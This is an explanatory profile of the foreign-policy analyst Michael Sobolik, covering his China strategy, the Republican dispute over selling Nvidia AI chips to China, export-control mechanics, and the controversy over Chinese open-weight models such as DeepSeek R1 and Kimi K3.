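# Michael Sobolik on China strategy, AI chips and the AI race

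## Who is Michael Sobolik, and what dispute is he part of?

Michael Sobolik is an American foreign-policy analyst who writes about the rivalry between the United States and China. He is a nonresident senior fellow at Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and wrote *Countering China's Great Game* (2024). He argues that the United States is in a cold war with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), that artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the main areas of that conflict, and that American companies should not sell advanced AI chips to China. The last position puts him at odds with Nvidia, which designs the chips, and with decisions of a Republican president. Nearly everyone in the dispute says that China is a rival and that America should stay ahead of it in AI, but they disagree about whether selling China chips helps America do so.

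### From the Senate to Hudson

Sobolik has a bachelor's degree in political science from Texas A&M University and a master's in international affairs from its Bush School of Government and Public Service, where he studied American grand strategy and US–China relations. He is not an engineer, so he has to rely on other people's measurements when his argument depends on what a particular chip can do.

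From 2014 to 2019 he was a legislative assistant to Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. In September 2019 he joined the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), another Washington think tank, as a senior fellow in Indo-Pacific studies. He ran the Indo-Pacific Security Program there and hosted the Great Power Podcast. According to AFPC, he drafted legislation in the Senate on China, Russia, India, Taiwan, North Korea, Cambodia and missile defence.

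He moved to Hudson between May 2024 and January 2025. He spoke there as a guest in April 2024, about his new book, and AFPC still lists testimony he gave on 16 May 2024. The earliest event he moderated for Hudson, a discussion of human rights policy toward China, took place on 28 January 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Michael Sobolik* page. Hudson still called him a senior fellow after an event he took part in there on 25 June 2026, but now lists him as a nonresident senior fellow, a title think tanks usually give to people whose main job is elsewhere. Hudson does not name another job, and his biography there lists no government post since the Senate.

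As a think-tank strategist, Sobolik writes policy memos and op-eds, appears at panel events and testifies to Congress. The three pieces of testimony that AFPC lists deal with American ties to Southeast Asia (2021), the budget of the office that handles US island territories (2022) and the CCP's "development offensive" abroad (2024), and none is about chips. He came to AI from China strategy, and his commentary still ranges well beyond AI. The Spectator's *Michael Sobolik* page includes a column on the 17 chief executives who were to travel with President Trump to meet Xi Jinping, and another that treats a smuggling case over a crop fungus as a new front in the CCP's "cold war against Americans". In August 2026 Civitas Institute, a research centre in Texas, published his essay on open AI models.

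### Compute, licences and models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains it by running large amounts of data through it and gradually adjusting those numbers. Using the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and with millions of users it also takes an enormous amount of calculation. Specialised chips do the arithmetic for both training and inference, and the processing power they supply is called compute. A company with more compute can train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more customers.

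China has strong engineers and plenty of electricity, but it is short of compute. In June 2026, David Feith, a colleague of Sobolik's at Hudson, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). He also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that put 2026 production at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. Feith wants tight controls, so he is likely to pick figures that favour them. But CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, which criticises how Washington has carried out its chip policy, also ranks the gap in computing resources as almost certainly the largest single American advantage.

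An export control is a rule that bars companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips and decides on the licences. BIS works largely from two lists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Commerce Control List covers items for export, particularly "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, while the Entity List names foreign buyers, both firms and people, whose activities the US government thinks run against its security or foreign policy. Since 2020 the rules have also applied to factories outside the United States that use American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei.

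A licence requirement is weaker than a ban because BIS can switch between telling applicants to expect a refusal and deciding case by case, without any new law. This let the Trump administration block Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reverse the decision in July. Some in Congress therefore now want to put limits into law, most prominently through the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill from Florida Republican Brian Mast.

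Chip designers can also make chips that fall just below any technical threshold. In October 2022 BIS restricted two Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS restricted those chips too, partly by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory that suits it to inference. Each round took BIS about a year, and Chinese firms could buy the chips in the meantime.

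Export controls have a further gap, unrelated to thresholds. They traditionally apply when an object crosses a border, but a company can use chips without moving them across one. As Feith told the senators, a Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even Virginia. The Biden administration issued a restriction on such rentals in its last days, but the Trump administration withdrew it and, as of June 2026, had not replaced it.

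Controlling AI models is a separate problem from controlling chips. Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which export licensing can't recall once they are published. Many of the best open-weight models now come from China. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, reported that Chinese models were gaining popularity in the United States because they are affordable and efficient. Someone like Sobolik therefore has to worry about Americans using Chinese models as well as selling chips to China.

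Distillation links the two. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains another model on them, so that the second learns to imitate the first. AI companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The complaint is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. Feith calls such "distillation attacks" the AI age's mass theft of intellectual property, and says that Chinese labs carry them out at scale. This matters to the chip debate because a lab that is short of compute can use distillation to gain some of the abilities that another lab used its own compute to develop.

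### The split among Republicans

There used to be a near consensus on denying China advanced chips. The first Trump administration put Huawei and other Chinese firms on the Entity List, and the Biden administration extended the controls to whole classes of chips and chipmaking machines. The second Trump administration has tightened some rules and loosened others. The loosening has divided Republicans, above all the approval of sales to China of the H20 and later the much more powerful H200.

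Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been the most persistent advocate of selling AI chips to China. Brown (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, reported that he met Trump and then the senators on 3 December 2025. The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition* reported that before the Capitol Hill meetings, Huang said he supported export controls, but that offering the Chinese weakened chips would only push them away without slowing Beijing down. Nvidia stands to earn a great deal if he is right.

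David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor whom Trump made his AI and crypto "czar", made the strategic case inside the White House for letting Chinese companies buy American chips. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, the reasoning is that such sales give Huawei and similar companies less reason to redouble their efforts to catch up with Nvidia. In a broader version of the argument, American chips should be at the centre of AI infrastructure everywhere, because whoever supplies the foundation keeps the lead. Sacks also criticised the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Invezz (2026), he reposted a claim that it would undermine Trump's authority over chip exports.

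Sacks's term as czar ended in March 2026, and he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). By June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), influence over AI policy was passing to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains BIS.

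Sobolik belongs to the camp that wants China to get no advanced chips. Its members in Congress include Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on China. It also includes former officials such as Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, who called the idea that sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers a "fantasy". In May 2026 the technology-policy analyst Neil Chilson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Mast's bill would help China. Sobolik replied there, in *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, that China had already used American chips for military training.

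The camps are closer than they sound. Feith acknowledges that the administration's stated policy is that Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation, should not go to China, and Huang says he accepts controls. They are fighting over the next tier down, chips that can be a generation old by American standards and still far better than anything Chinese firms can make in quantity.

The dispute rests partly on a factual question about how China would respond to chip sales. The Congressional Research Service reports both the view that sales might keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers and the view that they might give China the advanced chips it cannot yet make. It also notes that in 2014 Beijing set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry, in every part of the supply chain, by 2030. Beijing set that goal years before the recent controls, so sales seem unlikely to persuade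 it to give up on Huawei. They could still speed up or slow down Huawei's progress, and the camps disagree about which. Feith thinks that relaxing the controls would subsidise China's effort, because chips bought now would help Chinese firms build better models and cloud services and then sell them to third countries.

Most Republican politicians have stayed out of the public dispute. Moolenaar did criticise the deal to give the government a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales in China, as Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) reported that August. But a month later, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) described China hawks who kept raising concerns but stopped short of challenging the president. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said unease was growing in private,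 which is thin evidence for how many Republicans would vote against Trump on this. The hawks have help from Democrats, including Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who criticised the H200 approval.

### Between think tank and government

Hudson is a natural home for the second camp. According to Jewish Insider's *Hudson Institute names Joel Scanlon as new president and CEO* (2026), the institute has close ties to the Republican Party's hawkish, more interventionist side. Former officials fill its senior ranks. Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in Trump's first term, joined as a distinguished fellow and chaired the advisory board of its China Center, which Hudson launched under Miles Yu, a former China adviser at the State Department.

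Feith wrote about Asia for the *Wall Street Journal*, then served in the first Trump administration as deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs. He later became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and went from there to Hudson, according to Hudson Institute's *Hudson Welcomes David Feith, Michael Solon, and Nathan Simington to Research Staff*. Fortune (2025) named him among several officials whom the White House fired in early April 2025, after Trump met the activist Laura Loomer. The administration blocked the H20 that same month, so his dismissal doesn't show that the hawks had lost the argument over chips. By June 2026 Feith was back before the Senate as a witness, urging it to pass six bills on issues ranging from chip smuggling to rented compute.

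Sobolik moved from the Senate to think tanks and has so far not gone back, but he works close to lawmakers. In April 2026 he and Feith moderated a Hudson event on the security of American communications networks. On 25 June, a month after Chilson's attack on the AI OVERWATCH Act, Sobolik appeared at Hudson with Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Mast, the bill's sponsor, to discuss what Congress should do about export controls.

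## What strategy toward China does he propose?

Sobolik's stance on export controls is part of a wider strategy, which he laid out in April 2024 in a short book, *Countering China's Great Game*. Sobolik (2024) claims that the United States is losing its new cold war with the CCP because officials in Washington keep reacting to Beijing's moves. He wants them to choose where to compete, and to pick places where the party is weak. His main target is the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), the programme of Chinese-financed infrastructure abroad that Xi Jinping announced in 2013.

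### From the Qin dynasty to the Belt and Road

In *Xi's Imperial Ambitions Are Rooted in China's History*, an excerpt published in Foreign Policy, Sobolik (2024) says that China's territory grew fourfold between the founding of the Qin dynasty in 221 BC and the fall of the Qing in 1912. He cites this growth to dispute the view of Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, that imperial China was "a satisfied empire with limited territorial ambition". Sobolik thinks this history gave China a "strategic culture": a national story of greatness, fall and restoration, an identity that grows out of the story, and a foreign policy that follows from both. This culture draws on two old ideas, *zhongguo*, the Middle Kingdom at the centre of the world, and *tianxia*, its claim to rule "all under heaven". He sees the CCP as one part of this longer history, like a tributary in a long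 river.

He grants that nomads raided early China and that Western powers preyed on it in the Opium Wars. Even so, the fourfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two endpoints more than 2,100 years apart and much of the growth came under the Qing, whose rulers were Manchu conquerors from the north-east. It also doesn't set China apart from Russia or the United States, which grew by conquest too. Foreign Policy's own subheading calls China's record "as expansionist as any other power". A reader can agree that China isn't peaceful by nature and still doubt that dynastic habits explain a port loan today.

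Unusually for a hawk, Sobolik doesn't make regime change the goal, because the history makes him doubt that a democratic China would stop seeking hegemony (his own answer is "Maybe"). In *All Roads Leading to Beijing?*, his testimony to the House select committee on China, Sobolik (2024) says that only the Chinese people can change China politically. He sees Washington's job as distracting Beijing, to "lull it into stagnation" and, with luck, head off the party's rise.

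Sobolik sees the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) as the current form of China's old imperial project. Roughly 150 of the world's 195 countries have signed memoranda on it, and Chinese-backed loans pay for most of the work. He calls it a geopolitical gambit to turn Eurasia, and eventually everywhere else, away from America. *U.S.-China relations* (2024), Mark Melton's favourable review in the Washington Examiner, cites his evidence that South-East Asian opposition to China's island-building faded after several governments there received BRI money, and that countries with BRI projects criticise China's treatment of the Uyghurs less often. In a 2024 radio interview with The Federalist, Sobolik added that Chinese workers build the projects and that much of the benefit flows back to China. He isn't reassured by the recent slowdown in new projects, because he thinks Beijing has moved on to using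 its existing investments for political and military ends.

Melton also reports Sobolik's view that Xi would accept wasting billions if the BRI reshaped the world order. This makes the theory hard to refute with financial results, since both profits and losses are consistent with it. The political patterns are better evidence, though governments already friendly to Beijing may have been more likely to join.

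### Going on offence

Sobolik opposes competing with the BRI by offering poor countries better loans, as many China hawks want to do, because he expects Beijing will always spend more. He prefers to find what a rival fears and make it spend heavily on defending against it, as the Pentagon did with Moscow in the 1980s. The Pentagon suspected that Moscow had an outsized fear of American bombers, so it bought more B-1s than it otherwise would have. The Soviets then spent money on fighters and air-defence missiles that they could have spent on nuclear weapons. Sobolik thinks the BRI's weakness is imperial overstretch, and he traces it to two places inside China where the party feels insecure.

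One is Xinjiang, the western region where both the Trump and Biden administrations said China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs. Three of the BRI's six overland routes cross it, including the $62 billion China–Pakistan corridor, which starts in the Xinjiang city of Kashgar. Sobolik infers that the party wants the region subdued partly to keep those routes safe. America already bans imports made with Uyghur forced labour, but even perfect enforcement would not stop trains from crossing Xinjiang.

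Sobolik proposes a new kind of sanction, modelled on Section 311 of the Patriot Act, which lets the government cut suspected money launderers off from American banks. Washington would name Xinjiang a "jurisdiction of primary humanitarian concern". American banks could not then provide financial services to any entity that helps or profits from commerce there, including goods in transit. Miller (2024), in *Foreign policy expert reveals 2 key offensive strategies US must 'seize' on*, quotes Sobolik offering China the dollar or genocide, "but you can't do both." Because so much world trade uses dollars, a Kazakh freight company or a European importer would also have to choose between the Xinjiang route and the dollar system.

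Sobolik says his proposed sanction could cut half of the BRI in Eurasia off from dollar banking. That half refers to three of six routes, not to the value of the cargo, and most of China's trade with Europe goes by sea. The sanction would still do serious damage, above all to Pakistan and Central Asia. Beijing's obvious defence is to settle more trade in its own currency. Sobolik replies that this wouldn't protect partners who need dollars, and he cites a 2022 Congressional Research Service finding that there was no sign of a shift away from the dollar as the main reserve currency. But Washington had not tried anything like his sanction at that point, and doing so would give dozens of countries a new reason to look for alternatives to the dollar.

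The other weak point is information. In a 2013 memo known as Document No. 9, the party listed constitutional democracy, civil society and Western journalism among the threats to its rule, and ordered officials to "purify" opinion online. They do much of this through the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The United States already funds Chinese-language news and software that gets round the firewall, but Chinese citizens who use them risk punishment. Sobolik would shift the burden to the censors by having the United States hack the firewall, making it less effective and more expensive to run. He admits that targets must be chosen carefully, because putting malware into WeChat, an app that ordinary people depend on, is "categorically different" from hacking the police ministry that oversees the censorship. He cites China's own conduct as precedent, including the 2014 theft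 of records from the US government's personnel office.

This proposal fits poorly with his modest goal. He says he isn't trying to change China's government, yet the attack is meant to expose the party's "legitimacy problem with its own people". Leaders in Beijing would probably see little difference between exposing that problem and trying to change the government.

### Praise and objections

Melton, who is managing editor at Hudson Institute, which Sobolik later joined, called the book an excellent handbook. Francis Sempa, who mentioned no such tie, compared its account of strategic culture to George Kennan's famous 1947 article on the sources of Soviet conduct in his review, *Defeating China's 'Great Game' in Cold War II*. Coyle's review for the Australian Naval Institute, *Countering China's Great Game*, credited Sobolik with proposing practical measures, while most books on the Chinese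 threat only warn about it. But Coyle also raised a risk that American reviewers tend to miss. China put punishing trade sanctions on Australia after the Australian government spoke up about responsibility for COVID, and smaller allies could suffer again in a fight that Washington picks.

The most thorough criticism came in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Review of "Countering China's Great Game"*. The reviewer found Sobolik convincing on Xinjiang and on the BRI's continuing potential for harm, but worried about escalation. Nobody knows how Xi would react if America hampered China's land trade with Europe. He might put more military pressure on American allies in Asia, and an accidental clash becomes more likely the less the two governments talk.

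Sobolik anticipated this objection. In his testimony he says that democracies have no duty to make allowances for the party's "pathologies", an argument the reviewer called compelling in principle. But that argument is about fairness and doesn't address the objection, which is about risk. He gave a better answer in the Federalist interview, borrowing from Matt Pottinger's foreword to the book. He argued that Marxist-Leninist regimes treat reassurance as room to advance, so backing down is itself destabilising. He also said Reagan got his best results from Moscow when he negotiated from strength. Sobolik wants "measured" brinkmanship and concedes that it wouldn't be free of risk. He doesn't estimate in either reply what Beijing would do after losing dollar access on three trade corridors, and the case for calling the risk manageable depends on that.

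The reviewer fears losing cooperation with Beijing on climate change, fentanyl and the spread of AI, and thinks only the great powers together can contain these problems. Sobolik doesn't think the cooperation is worth much. He said "Forget it" about the Biden administration's fentanyl working group with Beijing and argued for penalties instead. The reviewer notes that Beijing had already suspended nuclear arms control talks and sees this as a sign that the relationship is delicate. Sobolik could use the same fact to show that Beijing starts and stops cooperation as it pleases. AI is a harder case for him, because a dangerous model could hurt both countries no matter who built it.

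The reviewer also complained that Sobolik simplifies liberal internationalism and that he chose to quote Elon Musk as a defender of the view that China has a peaceful past. This is partly fair. Musk is an easy target, but Sobolik also challenges Kissinger, quoting against him a history of China that Kissinger himself packed for Nixon's 1972 trip.

The last objection is that if America uses up its coercive measures quickly, it will have few left when China next does something worse. The book's two big proposals face this criticism, since a bank ban on a whole region is hard to apply gradually. A year later, Sobolik suggested a penalty that could be applied in small steps.

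### A hundred visas per incursion

*Thinking Too Small*, Sobolik's essay for the Ronald Reagan Institute, is about willpower. For fifteen years, he says, Americans have called one Chinese advance after another a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957, and then failed to act. He looks to the 1940s for an explanation. Franklin Roosevelt believed that he could manage Stalin personally and that generosity would be repaid. Stalin then overreached by forcing communist governments on Eastern Europe, which alerted Americans to the Soviet threat. When Sputnik went into orbit twelve years after the war, the country responded with unity and focus.

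Xi has been more careful. He relies on "grey-zone" tactics, hostile steps that each fall short of war, such as building and arming artificial islands in the South China Sea. Chinese flights across the median line of the Taiwan Strait rose more than fivefold between January and August 2024. In *A Strategy to Protect Taiwan from China*, an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Sobolik adds that the number of Chinese naval vessels near Taiwan doubled over the same months, and that Taiwan must send out between a quarter and a half of its combat ships to match them.

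The Cold War comparison is discouraging for Sobolik's own strategy, because he says it took Stalin's blunders to rouse Americans then and even COVID did not rouse them this time. He is asking political leaders to build the resolve that previously came from a shock.

Sobolik agrees with those who urge caution that responding to Chinese ships with American ships could start a war over Taiwan. He proposes penalizing China in another area instead. Trump would tell Xi that for every "sea or naval incursion" against Taiwan, Washington will cut the number of student visas available to Chinese applicants by 100.

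The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one incursion. For an exercise with 40 aircraft and 10 ships, it would be 100 visas if the exercise counts once and 5,000 if every craft counts. The wording doesn't clearly include aircraft, though Sobolik's main statistic is about flights. Ten incursions a day would mean 1,000 visas a day and 365,000 a year, more than the number of Chinese students in the United States. The penalty would run out within months unless officials defined incursions so narrowly that they excluded routine flights, which are what he wants to stop.

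The visa scheme might make Xi think twice about some of the daily pressure, but it is unlikely to deter an invasion or a blockade he had already decided on. Sobolik also values it as an experiment, since Beijing's reaction would show how much Xi cares about the visas. Sobolik gives two reasons why Xi should care: party elites want American degrees for their children, and student visas are useful for spying. But a general cut would first hurt ordinary applicants and the universities that need their fees. Well-connected families would be best placed to get the remaining visas or to send their children to Britain, so Washington would have to pick out their children by name to hurt the elite.

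Beijing could respond by continuing its flights and letting its students go elsewhere, or by retaliating against Americans in China. It could also withhold rare earths, the metals used in the magnets in motors and brakes, as it did in April 2025 in response to Trump's tariffs. By Sobolik's own account, the administration then made concessions on Chinese student visas in exchange for six months of rare earth exports. So both sides can respond to pressure in one area by applying pressure in another.

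Sobolik was angry about that deal, in which Trump agreed to continued visas for Chinese students in exchange for car parts. He wrote that good strategy means trading away things of little value to you, and he thinks America needed to screen Chinese students more strictly anyway. Yet his own plan also offers Beijing continued visas, in return for restraint around Taiwan. If Chinese students in sensitive fields are the security risk he describes, Washington has reason to cut their visas whatever happens near Taiwan, so Beijing has little reason to believe that restraint would protect them.

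### TikTok, Radio Free Asia and the quarrel with Trump

The visa deal is one example of Sobolik's complaint that Trump bargains with security measures. In *The Cost of American Prosperity*, Sobolik (2025) argues that the problem runs through both parties because Americans refuse to believe in trade-offs. Since the 1990s they have told themselves that trade with China would make them rich and China free. He doesn't deny that it made Americans richer. In *Bankrolling Our Own Downfall*, Sobolik (2026) cites an estimate that American consumer prices in 2017 would have been 27 per cent higher if China's share of US imports had stayed where it was before China joined the World Trade Organization. He still thinks decoupling is worth the higher prices.

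TikTok is his main case. A 2024 law forbids companies such as Apple and Google to carry apps that a foreign adversary controls, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump paused its enforcement on his first day back in office, which Sobolik considers illegal. Sobolik (2025) explains in *Stop Giving Beijing an Advantage Through TikTok*, a memo for Hudson, that a buyer can satisfy the ownership rule by reducing the stake of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to below 20 per cent. But the law also bars any continuing operational tie, including over the algorithm that decides what users see. The deal then under discussion would have left the algorithm with ByteDance and leased it to an American company. That September, Trump's team announced a framework with a similar lease and a board seat for ByteDance. Sobolik and Short (2025) replied in *TikTok Is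 a National Security Threat*, "Licensing is not ownership and monitoring is not control."

His legal argument is stronger than his evidence of manipulation. The memo relies on research from the Network Contagion Research Institute, which found that TikTok showed more pro-CCP material than Instagram or YouTube, and that heavy users thought better of China's human rights record. The first finding is worrying, but the second is a correlation, and people who already like China may spend more time on the app. Sobolik also points to a burst of videos in April 2025 promoting cheap goods direct from Chinese factories. The memo calls the rise in their visibility "suspicious" and notes that it coincided with a Chinese government campaign, but in essays soon afterwards he wrote that TikTok had "artificially boosted" them. New tariffs of up to 145 per cent would have made bargain-hunting videos popular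 without any help from Beijing. Still, the law depends on who controls the app, so he doesn't need to prove past manipulation to argue that Trump should enforce it.

He was just as critical when the administration moved to defund Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts news into China, and froze foreign aid that supported the National Endowment for Democracy. He called this unilateral surrender. If the party fears ideas most, as Document No. 9 suggests, America was giving up its best weapon and getting nothing in return. He also accuses Biden's officials of lobbying against the Uyghur forced labour bill and covering up the FBI's investigation of the 2023 spy balloon, all for the sake of talks that produced little.

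In June 2025 Sobolik also praised Trump for blocking Nvidia's modified chips, closing the tariff loophole used by the Chinese retailers Temu and Shein, and tightening controls on Huawei. In *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation* (2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing that May, Sobolik says Trump did more in his first term than any other president to correct China policy. He also commends the government's backing of MP Materials, an American rare earth producer. But he calls the second term "mixed". Trump started a trade war without preparing for China to cut off rare earths, dropped a threatened tariff on countries arming Iran once evidence pointed to China, and approved the sale of advanced chips.

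By then Sobolik's emphasis had shifted. His book was about attacking the BRI, but in 2026 he named reducing America's exposure to Beijing in a crisis as the top economic priority. He proposed steps such as stockpiling drug ingredients and removing Chinese "kill switches" from data centres and other infrastructure. This partly addresses the worry about escalation, because Washington could cut Xinjiang's trade off from the dollar at much less risk if Beijing could no longer retaliate by withholding magnets or medicines.

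## What does he think is at stake in the AI race?

Sobolik believes that whichever country leads in AI will also lead in the industries that depend on it. He expects the CCP would use such a lead to steal from Americans, spy on them and sabotage their infrastructure. He made this argument in *Embodied AI*, a 2025 Hudson Institute memo on AI that acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles and drones. A year later he had a more immediate worry, the Chinese language model Kimi K3, and he proposed banning Chinese open-weight models from the United States.

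### Chips, power and talent

In the memo, Sobolik names three inputs to AI progress: high-end chips, electricity for data centres, and people who can build and train models. He describes America's plan as staying ahead on chips and keeping the best ones away from China. China is short of chips, so it tries to put AI to use faster and more cheaply. Beijing subsidises robot makers so they can get products to market quickly and undercut foreign competitors, as Huawei did in telecoms and DJI in drones. China passed the United States in factory robots per worker in 2021 and Germany by 2023. Sobolik expected Chinese companies to build more than half of the world's humanoid robots in 2025.

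Sobolik proposes much less on power and talent than on chips. His main idea on power is to remove Chinese-made inverters, which connect solar and wind farms to the grid, because someone could switch them off remotely. None of the memo's recommendations deals with talent. In *US-China AI Competition and Beijing’s Travel Ban on AI Researchers*, Sobolik (2026) stressed investment in American education. But his plan to cut student visas whenever China sends forces toward Taiwan would shut out some people American labs might want to hire.

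Sobolik calls the export controls "largely successful", citing a June 2025 count in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran 87 AI data centres and Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei ran 39. The count is poor evidence because it covers only three companies on each side, and data centres can hold very different numbers of chips. It also comes from a single date, and American cloud companies were already ahead before the US restricted any AI chips. Sobolik adds that Chinese data centres generally run on American chips, so plenty of them evidently reached China.

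He has better evidence from Chinese executives. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A Tencent vice president made a similar complaint in 2025. The estimates Feith gave the Senate, which put American production at more than 40 times Huawei's, also support Sobolik.

Sobolik compares the AI race to the race for the atomic bomb. German chemists discovered fission in 1938, but the Nazis ran short of uranium and heavy water, persecuted many of the scientists they needed and cut political support for the project. Funding for the American programme grew from $6,000 in 1940 to $2 billion within five years. Sobolik thinks that if Stalin had got the bomb first, the rest of the century would probably have been a story of "global totalitarianism". He believes Xi understands AI's military value in a way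 that Hitler never understood the bomb's.

The comparison with the atomic bomb explains why Sobolik would sacrifice a lot to win, but AI develops and spreads differently. A bomb either works or it doesn't, and for four years only the United States had one. AI improves gradually, companies sell it to anyone who pays, and competitors often match a model within months.

### Armed robots and hostile regimes

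China displayed a robotic dog with an automatic rifle on its back at a 2024 exercise with Cambodia. Sobolik quotes Chinese military researchers who want humanoid robots for city fighting because they can use spaces built for people, attack in swarms and draw fire away from soldiers. One analyst he cites calls casualties in street fighting the biggest obstacle to taking Taiwan. Within China, humanoid robots help direct traffic in the city of Mianyang, and a spherical robot with a net gun has joined police patrols in Hangzhou and Wenzhou.

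This is good evidence that the Chinese army and police are interested in robots, but much weaker evidence that the robots would be useful in a fight. Fewer than 30 per cent of the humanoid robots in a Beijing half-marathon in April 2025 finished it. Sobolik also puts a lot of weight on the contrast between Boston Dynamics, an American company, showing its robot breakdancing and China's Unitree announcing a robot boxing match. Both were publicity, and he acknowledges that the US and China are both training drones to strike autonomously.

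The memo discusses the fear that robots will wipe out humanity. Elon Musk told Ted Cruz, Sobolik's old boss, that the chance might be 10 or 20 per cent within five to ten years. Sobolik thinks the chance is small. Today's robots, he says, aren't self-aware, learn from data that people select, and do a limited set of tasks. He is far more worried that a hostile regime will use AI to steal technology, sabotage infrastructure and attack Americans, because he thinks the CCP is already doing such things by other means. He cites TikTok, the fentanyl trade and attacks on the food supply.

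Sobolik is probably right that misuse by a government will come sooner, since it needs no new breakthrough. His reasons for discounting the danger of losing control of AI apply to the robots of 2025, but he accepts that artificial general intelligence, AI that can take on new tasks in new settings by itself, could one day surpass human thinking. Such a system could do enormous harm without being conscious or having a body. A government could also lose control of an AI it had built to attack someone else, so the two dangers can occur together.

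His recommendations follow from the fear of misuse. He would ban Chinese robots and robot parts from the United States and make Chinese companies sell the robotics firms they own there. He would help American manufacturers by offering them cheaper loans, signing long-term contracts with rare earth producers and waiving tariffs on parts from allies. Chinese makers of humanoid robots still depend on Western suppliers for high-end sensors and for ball screws, which turn rotation into straight-line motion, so he would also restrict exports of both to China.

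The ban on parts would hurt some of the companies it is meant to protect. Sobolik reports that American makers of farm robots can't get motors, batteries and solar panels outside China at an acceptable price. He admits that replacing batteries and panels will take longer, but still wants Congress to pass the prohibitions promptly. His export controls also have a diplomatic problem. He wants help from allies such as Japan and Germany because European and Japanese companies dominate high-end ball screws, yet he also suggests secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned one, to discourage BMW and Mercedes from putting Chinese AI in their cars.

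### Censorship in DeepSeek

The carmakers' interest in DeepSeek's R1 model worried Sobolik partly because R1 censors its answers about Xi, the party's zero-COVID policy, Beijing's position on the war in Ukraine and controls on the Chinese internet. If such models spread around the world, he argues, Beijing will have a "stranglehold" on discussion of China. He also supported Texas's ban on DeepSeek on government devices. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security similarly barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

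ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) found that censorship has not made Chinese models uncompetitive, contrary to what some observers expected. That supports Sobolik's worry, because users evidently won't reject a censored model on their own. But many of them want help with code or customer service, where the party's views on Ukraine rarely come up. "Stranglehold" is too strong a word while people can easily ask another model and developers can retrain an open-weight model to answer questions it used to avoid.

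### Kimi K3 and the open letter

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) ranked it among the world's most capable models. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, the most powerful model from the American company Anthropic, on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). According to The Next Web, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

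Sobolik (2026), in *America’s NIMBY Problem with China*, treats the accusation as established. But the researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, five weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but it could hardly have built the whole model from them in that time.

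*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts in October. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but it can also see its own traffic. Some distillation probably took place, but nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability came from it.

Sobolik fears that American labs could lose the customers who pay for their research if a free Chinese model can do most jobs as well as an expensive American one. He says K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at a fraction of the cost, though Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's best model.

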